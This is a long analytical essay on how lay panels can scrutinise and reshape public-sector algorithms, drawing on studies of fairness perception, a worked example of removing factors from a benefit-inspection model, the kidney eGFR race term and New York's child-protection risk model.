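This account describes what a lay panel needs better than either alternative does, but the panel would still need experts. To describe a model's effects on different groups, somebody has to count its errors in each group and choose which errors to report. If lay people cannot follow these counts, they will depend on intermediaries for system-level justification too.

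### Exam grades and student visas

Pamuk tests her proposal on the algorithm that assigned A-level grades in the United Kingdom in 2020, after the exams, which decide many university places, were cancelled because of the pandemic. The algorithm combined each school's past results with teachers' predictions and rankings of their students, and she notes that it did not use machine learning. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most.

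A counterfactual explanation would have told these students to improve their school grades or ranking, further burdening the people the system had treated worst. A list of variables would have shown that school size mattered, but not whether this was a flaw. According to Pamuk, the most effective explanation was the government's account of its aims, limiting grade inflation and preserving the past distribution of grades, which people could connect to the schools that lost out. After public protests, the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. The algorithm had been properly authorised and, Pamuk says, had not discriminated on any legally protected ground, but the public judged it politically, in light of private schools' long-standing advantage.

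The case is good evidence that lay people can judge a system's goals, but weaker evidence that the official justification enabled them to do so. The students knew what grades they had expected, so they could see the damage for themselves. A benefit claimant has no expected inspection rate to compare with her own experience, so she would depend much more on what officials chose to publish.

In the second case, the US visa policy "Catch and Revoke", officials explained very little. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the State Department would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support for Hamas and other designated terrorist groups, and revoke the visas of those it found. Pamuk cites a report of 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government gave students no evidence and did not explain how it was using the tool.

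Pamuk argues that if the government told students which phrases to avoid, they would censor themselves without learning whether the policy was justified. A technical list of heavily weighted phrases might suggest bias, but experts would have to interpret it. She would ask instead how the developers defined "terrorist" and "antisemitic", whose posts they used as training examples, and whether the tool affects some nationalities more than others. She would also ask how the government weighs wrongly revoking a visa against missing a sympathiser. An ordinary voter could understand the answers.

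But the government would still have to give the answers, and voters would have to care about them. The affected students are foreign nationals who cannot vote in US elections. A government could meet Pamuk's standard by openly defending the policy to a majority that approves of it. She acknowledges that justification empowers the public only where there are critical citizens and effective ways to sanction officials.

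Pamuk defends accountability after the fact, which may come only after a student has lost her visa, and says that full democratisation would also require public participation at the design stage. Citizens who can force an official to resign still have not chosen the model. To help choose it, they need much the same information about goals and effects before the agency starts to use it.

### Reading a table of errors

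Experiments give some idea of whether people can follow that information. In its basic form, the information is a table of right and wrong predictions, which data scientists call a confusion matrix. For the invented city, it looks like this.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| City inspects | 91 | 409 |
| City does not inspect | 29 | 471 |

The 409 correct claims that the city inspects are false positives, and the 29 wrong claims that it misses are false negatives. The table can mislead because an official could describe either of two percentages as the rate of needless inspections. The city inspects 46% of all correct claims (409 of 880), and 82% of the claims it inspects are correct (409 of 500).

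*Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2020) tested how well lay people read confusion matrices, tables that compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes. The study used records from a tool that predicts whether defendants in Florida will reoffend. In a survey of 102 people, 98% had trouble with the terms. One person in an earlier interview wondered whether "positive" meant that the tool had rated a defendant as high risk or that the defendant had reoffended.

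The researchers then randomly gave 483 online workers one of five displays and asked them 11 questions. Participants with the standard table answered 6.65 correctly on average. Replacing the technical terms with plain descriptions, such as "labelled high risk" and "didn't re-offend", raised the average to about 8.2. A flow chart with the same plain labels raised it to about 8.9. Bar charts and tree diagrams did not clearly improve scores overall.

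More than half of the gain from plain labels came from questions that involved finding a number. The labels made no clear difference on questions that involved comparing groups or calculating percentages. The flow chart did help with those questions, which matter most for understanding a model's effects on groups. The participants were not a representative sample, and they earned a bonus for correct answers, so a tired audience at a public meeting might do worse. But they had been taught nothing, and a short lesson, which Shen and colleagues suggest but did not test, might help more than a better chart.

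### Applying a definition of fairness

A harder task is to apply a formal definition of fairness. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, presented three such definitions as hiring rules. Demographic parity requires an employer to make offers to the same share of male and female applicants. Equal opportunity requires one error rate to be the same for men and women. In one version this is the share of unqualified applicants who get an offer, and in the other it is the share of qualified applicants who are turned down. Equalised odds requires both rates to be the same for men and women.

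In a first survey, 147 people answered nine questions about demographic parity and got 6.2 right on average. But seven of the questions had only two possible answers, so someone guessing would get about four right.

In a second survey, 349 people each received one rule at random, illustrated with pictures. The questions were a less consistent test than before, and the researchers dropped the weakest ones for each rule. The average score on the remaining questions was 53% of the maximum. The rule about rejecting qualified applicants was the hardest. Adjusted for education, scores on it were 11 percentage points lower than on demographic parity, although only four questions about it were usable. People with a university degree scored 14 points higher than people who had not finished high school. Saha and colleagues worry that the people biased systems are likely to harm most may therefore find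 it harder to argue their case.

People who understood a rule better also tended to like it less. In the first survey, those who disagreed with demographic parity scored 7.0 on average, and those who agreed with it scored 5.5. The relationship was much weaker in the second survey, where it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in scores. Still, neither result gives an agency grounds to dismiss its critics as having misunderstood the rule.

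The low scores suggest that asking a panel to choose between "equal opportunity" and "equalised odds" would produce answers that mean little. They do not show that lay people cannot judge fairness, because someone may fail to apply an unfamiliar rule and still have good reasons for thinking that migration background should not count.

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) found something similar among people closer to the decision. In the study, 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers used a dashboard designed for people without technical training. How well participants thought they understood the fairness measures was only weakly related to how well they actually understood them, and the employees were no better than the job seekers at judging their own understanding. Only the time participants spent predicted whether they correctly identified the group facing bias. This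 may mean that more time helps, or that careful people take longer. With 70 participants, the study could also have missed weaker relationships.

Earlier evidence on confidence was mixed. In the first survey by Saha and colleagues, people who felt sure of the rule scored higher, but in the second, confidence and score were unrelated. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the flow chart improved participants' answers without making the information seem easier to them. An agency therefore cannot find out whether a panel has understood a model by asking its members whether they understand it.

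*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* sensibly recommends building comprehension checks into such tools. It also recommends giving more weight to the preferences of people who understand the measures better, which would be a mistake in a public agency. If education predicts comprehension, as Saha and colleagues found, the policy would shift power towards graduates. Claimants who misunderstand a badly explained table still have just as much at stake in an inspection. The agency should use the checks to test its own material, and rewrite a table that half the panel misreads.

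### Officials misread figures too

Civil servants who work with AI can also struggle to understand it. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 17 such civil servants in Amsterdam. The interviewees watched a short film about an imaginary car that finds rubbish in the streets, and discussed what would make it hard for citizens to challenge such a system. One recalled that colleagues had mistakenly described a model with an "intersection over union" score of 0.8 as 80% accurate.

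Intersection over union measures how well the area a model marks in an image matches the correct area. It is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the model and a human checker each draw a box of nine squares around a rubbish bag, and eight of the squares coincide. Together the boxes cover ten squares, so the score is 8/10, or 0.8. This is a good match for that bag, but the score does not measure how often the model mistakes something else for rubbish or how many bags it misses, so a model could score 0.8 on the bags it finds and still miss half the bags in the images.

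This is one person's recollection of one model, so it cannot show how common such mistakes are. But it is consistent with what a police modeller told Veale and colleagues about crash forecasts whose accuracy was misleading. Several of the Amsterdam interviewees also thought that councillors, department heads and legal staff needed to know more about AI. Many of the people who control models now would lose that control if misreading a metric were grounds for exclusion.

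Officials may also mistake disagreement for ignorance. In Amsterdam, a consultative council advised against using AI to assess applications for benefits. An interviewee who had helped to develop the proposal felt that the council had not fully understood the design, despite much effort to explain it. The interviewee may be right, but someone who helped to develop a system is poorly placed to judge whether its critics understand it.

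### How presentation changes the answer

People can read a display correctly and still reach a different verdict depending on its form. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked people in the United States which factors a model should use to predict reoffending or failure to repay a loan. Some participants saw a written summary of the data and others saw a scatterplot, which shows each person as a dot. The researchers recruited 80 people and analysed the answers of 75.

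Overall, participants were more likely to include a factor when they read about it in text. Text made them more willing to include factors specific to the decision, such as previous convictions or the size of a loan, but less willing to include age. In the loan scenario, the researchers' statistical model implies that text roughly doubled the odds of including the loan's size and cut the odds of including age by more than half. The study had few participants, so these magnitudes are uncertain.

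In the reoffending scenario, participants who were shown which people in the data had reoffended were also less likely to include a factor. On a scale from 0 to 100, women rated the fairness of the factors at 53 on average and men at 65, and people with more education gave lower ratings. An agency could therefore change the result by choosing different participants or a different chart.

In both formats, participants largely rejected factors that the researchers had deliberately chosen to be irrelevant, such as a defendant's height. Presentation seems to matter most for factors that people see reasons both for and against using, which are also the ones an agency would most need to ask about. Van Berkel and colleagues do not claim that either format produces the right answer, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that.

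Some participants complained that they had to judge each factor on its own, without seeing the whole picture. Their complaint is justified. In the invented city, someone who considered only district N would not know how closely it was linked to migration background, and so could not judge the effect of including or excluding the district.

### Questions to put to a panel

BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) examined what people would like to know about algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, commissioned the research in 2021. BritainThinks, a research firm, recruited 36 people with varied backgrounds, 32 of whom completed about four weeks of online tasks and group discussions. Most began with little idea of what an algorithm was, and some gave supermarket self-checkouts as an example.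 By the end, they were helping to design information pages.

Participants most wanted a description of the algorithm's role, the reason for using it, and a way to ask questions. Technical details came last of ten categories. They thought everything should be available somewhere, but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. Pamuk worries about this kind of reliance on intermediaries, though she is mainly concerned about contractors, while the participants had independent critics in mind.

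The ranking only partly supports Pamuk. Purpose came second. Effects on different groups are central to her proposal, but risks came seventh and impact eighth. People may not ask about these effects because they don't know a model can have them. Participants rated their understanding of the research at 7.9 out of 10, but BritainThinks did not test that understanding, and the other studies give little reason to trust such ratings.

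The evidence supports asking lay people about a model's purpose, the harm that each kind of mistake does, and whether particular factors are acceptable. They can also compare results for different groups if they have plain labels, a flow chart, time, and someone who can answer questions. An agency should show them how many inspections and missed errors each fairness definition would lead to, and let them choose between those results instead of asking them to choose a definition by name.

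Whoever writes the panel's questions may influence its decision by choosing which facts to include. In the invented city, a supporter of the model could truthfully say that it finds 91 wrong claims where random inspections would find 60, and disturbs 409 people with correct claims where random inspections would disturb 440. An opponent could also truthfully say that all 409 have a migration background. A panel that heard only the first statement might well decide differently from one that heard only the second. The agency should therefore let its critics help write the material and should test more than one version, because if the majority changes with the wording, the agency does not yet know what the panel wants.

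## Removing factors from a model

A panel in the invented city might first demand that the model stop counting migration background. People need no training to request this kind of change, called factor removal, because they only have to name a piece of information and object to its use. The effects are harder to foresee because of proxies such as district N.

Developers rarely ask the public which factors a model should use. *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input* (Simson, Draxler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 80 projects that involved outsiders in building AI. Only 10% of the projects let outsiders help with design tasks such as choosing models or factors.

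### Three versions of the same demand

An agency can respond to the panel's demand with deletion, refitting or proxy removal. Deletion takes the factor's term out of the formula and changes nothing else. Refitting deletes the term and then re-estimates the remaining weights from the same records. Proxy removal also takes out the factors that could stand in for the barred one, then refits the model on the rest.

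Deleting the 10 points for migration background (M) from the city's formula leaves

risk = 5% + 4 points × N

These scores are too low. They average 7%, although 12% of claims are wrong, and a city that inspected everyone above 10% would now inspect nobody. The error does no harm if the city ranks claimants and takes the top 500. One merit of deletion is that the district keeps its old weight of 4 points, which is the difference between people inside and outside the district who have the same migration background.

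Refitting changes the comparison. The software no longer has any information on migration background, so it compares everyone in the district with everyone outside it. In the district, 85 of 500 claims are wrong (9 + 76), or 17%. Elsewhere, 35 of 500 are wrong (20 + 15), or 7%. The refitted model is therefore

risk = 7% + 10 points × N

The weight on the district has risen from 4 points to 10, although nothing about the district has changed. Statisticians have a formula for this effect, which they call omitted-variable bias:

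new weight on N = old weight on N + weight on M × (share with M inside the district − share with M outside it)

= 4 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 10

So six of the ten points come from the factor the panel barred. The formula is exact for a model like the city's, which adds up percentage points, but only approximate for logistic regression, which Cnaf uses.

Deletion and refitting rank claimants in the same order when only one factor is left, but they may not when there are more. Suppose the model also added 6 points for a late declaration, and late declarations were equally common in all four groups. After deletion, someone outside the district who declares late scores 11% and a district resident who declares on time scores 9%, so the city inspects the late declarer first. After refitting, they score 13% and 17%, so the city inspects the district resident first. Refitting determines how far the district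 is allowed to stand in for migration background, so it is not a purely technical step that a panel can leave to the data scientists.

To remove proxies, someone has to decide what counts as one. One test is whether the other factors can predict the barred one. In the invented city, a person who knows only where claimants live can guess their migration background correctly 80% of the time, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. If the city drops the district too, the model has no factors left and gives everyone a risk of 12%. Real data contain many weaker links. Income, age and household size probably all have some connection with migration background, and banning every connected factor would leave very little to predict with. The city would need to choose a cut-off, which no statistical rule can determine. It would also have to keep recording migration background to run the test.

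### What removal does to 500 inspections

The city can afford 500 inspections whichever model it uses. The table compares the results, assuming as before that the records are accurate and that an inspection finds any error there is.

| Model | Inspected, with M | Inspected, without M | Wrong claims found (of 120) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both factors | 100% | 0% | 91 | 18.2% |
| N removed, refitted | 100% | 0% | 91 | 18.2% |
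| M removed, refitted | 80% | 20% | 85 | 17% |
| Both removed | 50% | 50% | about 60 | 12% |

Removing migration background from the model means the city finds six fewer wrong claims. The new model selects everyone in district N, so 100 people with a migration background who live elsewhere drop off the list, and 100 district residents without a migration background replace them. The first group has 15 wrong claims and the second has nine.

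The other 400 people with a migration background live in the district, and the city inspects them exactly as before. Winning might have made no difference to a claimant who led the campaign against the factor. Some of her neighbours now face an inspection largely because many people around them have a migration background.

By the same formula, removing the district instead would raise the weight on migration background to 12.4 points, and the city would still inspect the same 500 people.

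Only removing both factors gives the two groups equal treatment, but the city would then miss another 25 wrong claims. It would also disturb 440 people whose claims are correct, compared with 409 under the original model. A panel could reasonably accept or reject that trade-off, but could not judge it from the original weights, which would make the 10 points for migration background look like the source of most of the model's power. Most of that power remains when the factor is removed, because the district provides much of the same information.

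### When the records are biased

Past inspections may have given the city a false picture of who makes mistakes. Suppose inspectors used to check migrants' files more thoroughly, finding every error in them but only half of the errors in everyone else's. The city's records, and therefore all four models, would be the same as in the table, but people without a migration background would actually have 58 wrong claims instead of 29, bringing the total to 149.

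If inspectors now treat every file with the same care, they still find 91 wrong claims using the original model. They find 94 using the model without migration background, because the 100 newly inspected residents of the district turn out to have 18 wrong claims rather than nine. With random selection, they find about 75. Removing the factor now lets the city correct more errors and spread its inspections more evenly.

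Assuming past inspectors caught all the errors among migrants, the city does better without the factor if they caught less than 60% of the errors among people without a migration background, and worse if they caught more. Either way, an analyst who tested both models on the old records would report that the model without the factor finds six fewer wrong claims. An agency that defends a factor by citing lost accuracy therefore has to show that its records do not have the bias that critics complain of. Random audits like Cnaf's can help show this.

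Removing a factor does not correct the records, however. In this version of the city, the true difference in risk between the district and everywhere else is 7.8 points (18.8% against 11%), but the refitted model estimates it at 10 points. The weight on the district still reflects some of the old over-checking of migrants.

### Which factors people reject

Most of the research on which factors people consider fair concerns criminal justice. *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) studied views of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will offend again. The main survey had 576 respondents, of whom 196 were experienced workers on an online task platform and 380 came from a sample that roughly matched the US population. Respondents read that judges in a Florida county were using the tool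 for bail decisions, and rated the fairness of using ten of its factors on a seven-point scale. The table gives the results for the online workers, whose remaining answers were neutral.

| Factor | Fair to use | Unfair to use |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Defendant's own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of work and housing | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
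| Attitudes to crime | 40% | 51% |
| Safety of the neighbourhood | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 21% | 71% |

The broader sample ranked the factors similarly but agreed less. If a majority of the online workers could bar a factor, COMPAS would lose five of these ten factors.

The researchers also wanted to know why people object. They proposed eight properties that might matter:

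- whether anyone can assess the factor reliably
- whether it is relevant to the decision
- whether it is private
- whether people can change it by choice
- whether it causes the outcome
- whether using it could create a vicious circle
- whether using it could harm a legally protected group
- whether membership of such a group could cause it

In a pilot survey, respondents cited relevance as the reason for their judgments in 74% of cases, far more often than any reason related to discrimination. This fits the table, where people accept the use of what the defendant is accused of but reject the use of what his friends have done. But the list of factors included neither race nor sex, so the survey may understate how much discrimination matters to people.

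A simple statistical model could predict whether a respondent would call a factor fair from that person's ratings of the eight properties. For the online workers, it was right 88% of the time, compared with about 57% for always guessing "fair". The same model worked for most respondents, which suggests that they weigh the properties in much the same way and disagree mainly about which properties a factor has. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues find this hopeful, because data might settle disagreements such as whether a dangerous neighbourhood causes people to reoffend.

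Their hope may be too optimistic. People disagreed most about causes, which are also the hardest to establish from records. Some respondents may have disliked a factor first and then rated it irrelevant. The researchers checked for this by asking a separate group about the properties without mentioning fairness, and got similar ratings. The fairness question therefore probably didn't distort the answers, but a general dislike of a factor could still have shaped both sets of ratings. Even so, the eight properties give a panel something to discuss besides its feelings about each factor.

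In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) asked 234 people in the United States with a bachelor's degree which factors a model that predicts reoffending should use. Criminal history was accepted by 91.5% of them, age by 35.5%, sex by 17.5% and race by 6%. A panel that voted the same way would remove age, sex and race, each by a large majority.

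The main part of the same study complicates this result. Participants judged 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The two defendants in each pair had similar criminal records, but a model had rated one as low risk and the other as high risk. Some participants saw only the criminal records, while others also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. Each group called the different ratings fair in 54% to 58% of cases, and the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

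Participants could also explain their answers, and 66 of the explanations mentioned age. In 62% of these, the participant used age to defend the different ratings, often on the ground that younger people are less mature or have more time left to commit crimes. Only 13 explanations mentioned race, and in 11 of them the participant called the ratings unfair and gave race no weight. The numbers are small, and participants chose whether to write anything, but the pattern suggests that people firmly object to using race, while some who would reject age in a general question might rely on it when comparing two defendants. An agency that asks only the general question could remove a factor that its panel would want back after seeing some cases.

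Opinions on using race can change too. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies, most of them from the United States. In one of these, by Nyarko and colleagues, respondents generally opposed using race and gender to assess defendants before trial. Their support rose substantially once they learned that including these factors could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. Including race can help a minority group because the model can use it in the group's favour. If police arrest members of a minority for minor offences more readily, a past arrest is weaker evidence of the risk they pose, but a model can take this into account only if it includes race.

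Starke and colleagues also report two studies in which women objected to gender as a factor more strongly than men did, and two in which conservatives were more willing than liberals to accept sensitive factors. The result of a vote on removing a factor will therefore depend on who votes as well as on what they know.

### A public choice among 16,352 models

These surveys asked for opinions on single factors. Simson and colleagues let people make several design choices together, then built every model that could result. Their example was a model that predicts whether people on low incomes in the United States have public health insurance. The researchers told participants that it could help local governments find people who needed support, though no government was going to use it.

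Participants made four choices about the model. They chose which of nine racial and ethnic groups' records it should learn from, which allows 511 combinations. They also decided whether to exclude race, sex, both or neither as factors, how to record income (from four options), and whether to use a simple or a complex type of model. These choices allow 511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 possible models. Participants made four more choices about how to test the model.

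The researchers measured each model's performance with a score that combines the share of relevant cases it catches with the share of its flags that are right. They measured fairness by the largest gap between any two racial groups in how well the model worked. Some models were on the Pareto front, meaning that no other model in the set did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. The participants' most popular model lay very close to that front, although they had not seen any model's results when they chose.

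In the one study where the public could remove race and its choices led to actual models, the most popular model kept all racial groups in the records, used every factor including race and sex, left income as it was, and was of the complex type. Only 6% accepted race in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, but participants in that study were considering a model that might keep people in jail, rather than one that might help people get health insurance. The insurance study also warned participants that excluding a characteristic does not always make a system fairer, because other information can be related to it. Together with the results on minority outcomes, these differences suggest that many people object less to a factor itself than to what they expect an agency to do with it.

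When choosing which records to use, about half of the participants picked the same combination out of 511. The second most popular choice was to use only White people's data. A model built this way would make predictions about Black and Asian people without having learned from their records. The researchers suspect that their introduction played a part, since it mentioned that developers sometimes leave out small groups for privacy or simplicity. "White alone" was also at the top of a list whose order never changed, so some people may have just ticked the first box. An agency that followed this second choice would have done serious damage, and it could not have detected the problem from the vote count.

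The 517 participants were far from representative of the public. Most came through a music website, where the study was attached to a game about recognising songs made by AI. About 62% were men, their average age was 29, and 37% lived in the United States. Of the 199 entries from the United States, only nine came from people who identified as Black. This imbalance is more worrying because participants were somewhat more likely to include a racial group if they belonged to it. Many participants skipped questions. For each question, fewer than 10% said they did not understand it, but the study did not test their understanding.

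The good result for the most popular model calls for some caution, because a careful data scientist would probably also have kept all the data and all the factors by default. But experts do not always follow that default. Simson and colleagues cite a review of 59 studies by fairness researchers using COMPAS data, 53 of which had reduced race to two groups. Most participants in the insurance study who chose a method of comparison preferred to keep the groups separate. Even an unrepresentative public may therefore do better than experts who have fallen into a bad habit.

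The researchers recommend considering a public veto, in which the public can rule options out and developers choose among the rest. This would extend factor removal to every design choice. It would fit the evidence fairly well, because people seem to agree more readily on what is unacceptable than on what is best. For example, they split almost evenly over which of two measures of fairness to put first. But a veto needs a safeguard against a majority that would exclude a minority's records, and the researchers warn against a "tyranny of the majority".

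### Why removal is often cheap

A model often does not need a factor that an agency says it needs, because many different models can predict an outcome about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. Simson and colleagues found that many of their own 16,352 models performed equally or almost equally well but differed considerably in fairness, so a developer could have made some of them fairer without reducing performance.

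The effect arises because factors overlap. A benefits office may know a claimant's rent, address, income and number of moves, and each of these contains part of the information in the others. If the office drops one, the software shifts weight to the rest and loses little accuracy. With hundreds of factors, very many combinations may work about as well, and it would be a coincidence if all of them included the factor that people object to.

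But the same overlap can make removal pointless. In the invented city, the district replaces most of the information in migration background, so when that factor is removed, inspectors find only six fewer wrong claims, but four in five people with a migration background still face an inspection. Removing a factor may also barely reduce accuracy because the factor never had much to do with the outcome. People then lose nothing by its removal and may gain some dignity. An agency can tell these cases apart by refitting the model and checking how many people in each group it now selects, but not from the loss in accuracy alone.

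Two models that are about equally accurate overall can treat individuals very differently. The city's original model and the one without migration background have hit rates of 18.2% and 17%, yet they give different results for 200 of the 1,000 claimants. An official would be wrong to tell one of those 200 that the data required her inspection, because a model with a similar hit rate would not have selected her. This weakens the argument that lay people should defer to whatever model the data scientists produce. If several models are about equally accurate, accuracy cannot be the reason for choosing one of them, which leaves room for reasons from people other than the data scientists.

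Removing both factors makes the city miss a third of the wrong claims it would otherwise have found. Agencies should measure this loss in each case, and they are well placed to do so. The contractor who built the knife-crime score measured it for the police and could have shown residents the same figures.

### Race in the kidney equation

Removing race from the equation used to estimate kidney function has already affected thousands of people. Doctors calculate the estimate, known as eGFR, from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a patient's blood, using an equation that researchers fitted to study data. For years, several versions of the equation included a term for race that raised the result for Black patients, because Black participants in the studies had, on average, more creatinine in their blood at the same level of kidney function.

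A higher estimate means healthier kidneys, so the race term made Black patients appear less ill. In the United States this could delay a transplant, since patients who are not yet on dialysis start building up waiting time only when their estimate is low enough. Suppose the limit is 20, and the equation without race gives a patient an estimate of 18, so she qualifies. If a race term raises her estimate by 16%, it becomes 20.9, and she can't start building up waiting time until her kidneys get worse.

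Medical students and kidney specialists campaigned against the race term, and in 2021 a task force of two national kidney organisations recommended an equation that researchers had refitted without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) runs the national transplant system. According to its *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, the OPTN board voted in June 2022 to change its rules to prohibit calculations that include race. The ban took effect on 27 July 2022.

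The ban did not help people whom the old equation had already delayed, because they kept their later starting dates and the rules gave them no way to recover the lost time. After inviting public comment, OPTN put a remedy into force on 5 January 2023. Transplant programmes had a year to identify Black candidates on their lists who would have qualified earlier without the race term, and to apply for the missing time. UNOS, which ran the network under contract, quotes Precious McCowan in *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. McCowan, a kidney recipient and mother of a donor, sat on the committee responsible for kidney policy.

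OPTN's *6 Month Waiting Time Modification 1 Year Race Neutral eGFR Monitoring Report* records that programmes completed 6,103 corrections in the first six months. By then, 506 people with restored waiting time had received a transplant. Only 12 of the 232 active programmes had confirmed that they had finished checking their lists. The report warns against attributing a fall in deaths among waiting patients to the new rules, because deaths had fallen in other groups too.

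Better evidence came in March 2026, when Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of 181,314 transplant candidates in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*, 21,119 candidates had received extra time by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years, an average of about 2.4 years each. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the policy was associated with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. The policy was not assigned at random, so other changes in the same period could explain part of the increase. But the candidates did regain waiting time, which matters a great deal in a queue for a scarce organ.

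The case shows that an agency can remove a factor from an established formula across a whole country. It is less clear that lay people brought this about. Patients and the public took part, but doctors led the debate and a board made the decision. The remedy also depended on knowing candidates' race, the factor that the ban had removed. Only Black candidates could claim lost time, so if hospitals had stopped recording race when they stopped using it in the equation, they could not have identified the people they owed this time.

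Removing race was also unusually straightforward because it was a separate term with a known effect, the equation had few other factors, and anyone could calculate what a patient's result would have been without it. The estimate determines only when a patient's waiting time begins. Removing race does not change the weights that determine how much that time counts against other claims to a kidney.

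### A model with 279 factors

Child protection in New York City is a much harder case. Since 2018, the city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used a model to estimate a child's chance of suffering severe harm. The Markup obtained internal documents through a public records request, and its article *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that the model has 279 factors. ACS has the staff to give 200 or 300 cases a month an additional review, and it selects them by score. A review can lead to further interviews with relatives, referrals to services, or advice from the agency's lawyers.

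Race is not one of the 279 factors, but the agency acknowledges in its own audit that others, such as geography, may be partial proxies for it. The model uses a family's borough, zoning area and community district. It also uses the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the number of calls the agency has received about a child and their length in minutes. Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing*, a strongly critical article, adds that the model considers whether a parent was abused as a child and how the family manages its money. The model also considers earlier contact with ACS that led to no finding of abuse or neglect.

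The agency has already done what opponents of racial profiling usually ask for first. The result is similar to the invented city's after it removes migration background. Black families in New York are reported to ACS at seven times the rate of White families, so a count of past calls partly indicates race even if the model contains no address. Removing the three geographical factors might reassure people, but refitting the model would probably shift some of their weight to the count of past calls.

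The records may also be skewed. The model learned from cases of severe harm in 2013 and 2014, and according to the audit, the data probably contained some bias because ACS investigates some families at disproportionate rates. A lawyer at the New York Civil Liberties Union told The Markup that the agency distorts the data by watching some neighbourhoods more closely. ACS replies that it mixes past and current information and checks whether the model performs similarly for all racial groups. The audit also found that the model identified past cases of severe harm more accurately than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old. This is a serious argument for keeping the model, though severe harm is so rare that most of its warnings are still likely to be wrong.

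A panel could not work through this model's 279 factors as it would the city's two. Discussing each for five minutes would take more than 23 hours. Checking every pair for overlap would take 38,781 comparisons, and three or four harmless-looking factors can form a proxy together even when no two of them do. The number of possible selections of factors has 84 digits. Considering each factor separately would miss most of these connections, and voting factor by factor has the same problem.

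Letting the panel remove whole groups of factors would be more practical. ACS could sort the 279 factors into perhaps a dozen groups, such as location, poverty, health, the parent's own childhood, past findings of abuse, and past contact without any finding. The panel could also adopt a general rule based on the properties that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues identified, for example that nothing should count against a mother if she had no choice about it. That rule would exclude abuse she suffered as a child, and ACS staff could apply it to the rest of the list. Cnaf did something similar when it excluded data on claimants' behaviour.

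ACS would refit the model without each group of factors and report how many of the known cases of severe harm would no longer reach the top few hundred, and how the racial make-up of the reviewed families would change. Because many factors overlap, the panel might learn that the agency could drop past contact without findings and miss few additional cases. Or it might learn that doing so would miss several children who later suffered serious injuries, and face a hard decision. Either result would be more useful than an argument about the list of factors alone, provided the agency tested the models on more reliable records than those from 2013 and 2014.

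Work to remove factors from a model cannot begin until the people concerned know what it contains. ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the score has flagged a case. Several lawyers, advocates and parents first heard of the model from The Markup, seven years after the agency began using it.

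## Changing the weights on factors, goals and errors

A panel in the invented city might want migration background to count half as much, rather than remove it altogether. The city could give people an on-screen slider for each weight, but how a panel can sensibly use a slider depends on whether the weight applies to a factor, a goal or an error.

A factor's weight is a factual estimate. The 10 points for migration background estimate how much more often claims from people with that background turn out to be wrong, and new cases could show that the figure is mistaken. The weights on goals and errors are value choices, because past cases can't settle how much a goal or an error should count. A goal's weight expresses how much an agency cares about one aim, such as treating the most urgent patients, compared with another, such as treating those who would benefit most. An error's weight expresses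 how bad it is to inspect someone whose claim is correct, compared with missing a claim that is wrong.

### Turning down a factor

If the panel cuts the weight on migration background (M) from 10 points to 5, the city's formula becomes

risk = 5% + 5 points × M + 4 points × N

Claimants who have a migration background and live in district N now score 14%, although 19% of their claims are wrong. The score no longer matches the risk, so an official who relies on it will make mistakes. For example, if the city had decided to inspect everyone with a risk above 16%, it would now inspect nobody.

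The panel's change may also make no difference to who is inspected. The four groups score 14%, 10%, 9% and 5%, in the same order as before, so a city that can carry out 500 inspections will visit the same 500 people. The list changes only when the weight falls below 4 points and the 100 people who only live in the district move ahead of the 100 who only have a migration background. The other 400 people with a migration background stay on the list until the weight falls below −4, when the model would count their background as a sign of a correct claim.

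The result also depends on whether the data scientists refit the rest of the model after fixing the weight at 5. If they don't, the slider setting has no effect. If they do, the weight on the district, which is a proxy for migration background, rises from 4 points to 7. People who live in the district but have no migration background then score 13%, and people with a migration background who live elsewhere score 11%, so 100 people on the inspection list are replaced by 100 others.

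Lay people can still have good reasons to dispute a factor's weight. In the version of the city with biased inspection records, migration background truly added only 5 points outside the district and 1 point inside it. A panel that suspected this and asked for a lower weight would have been closer to the truth than the software. But its claim would have been factual, and the city should check such claims with random audits rather than a vote.

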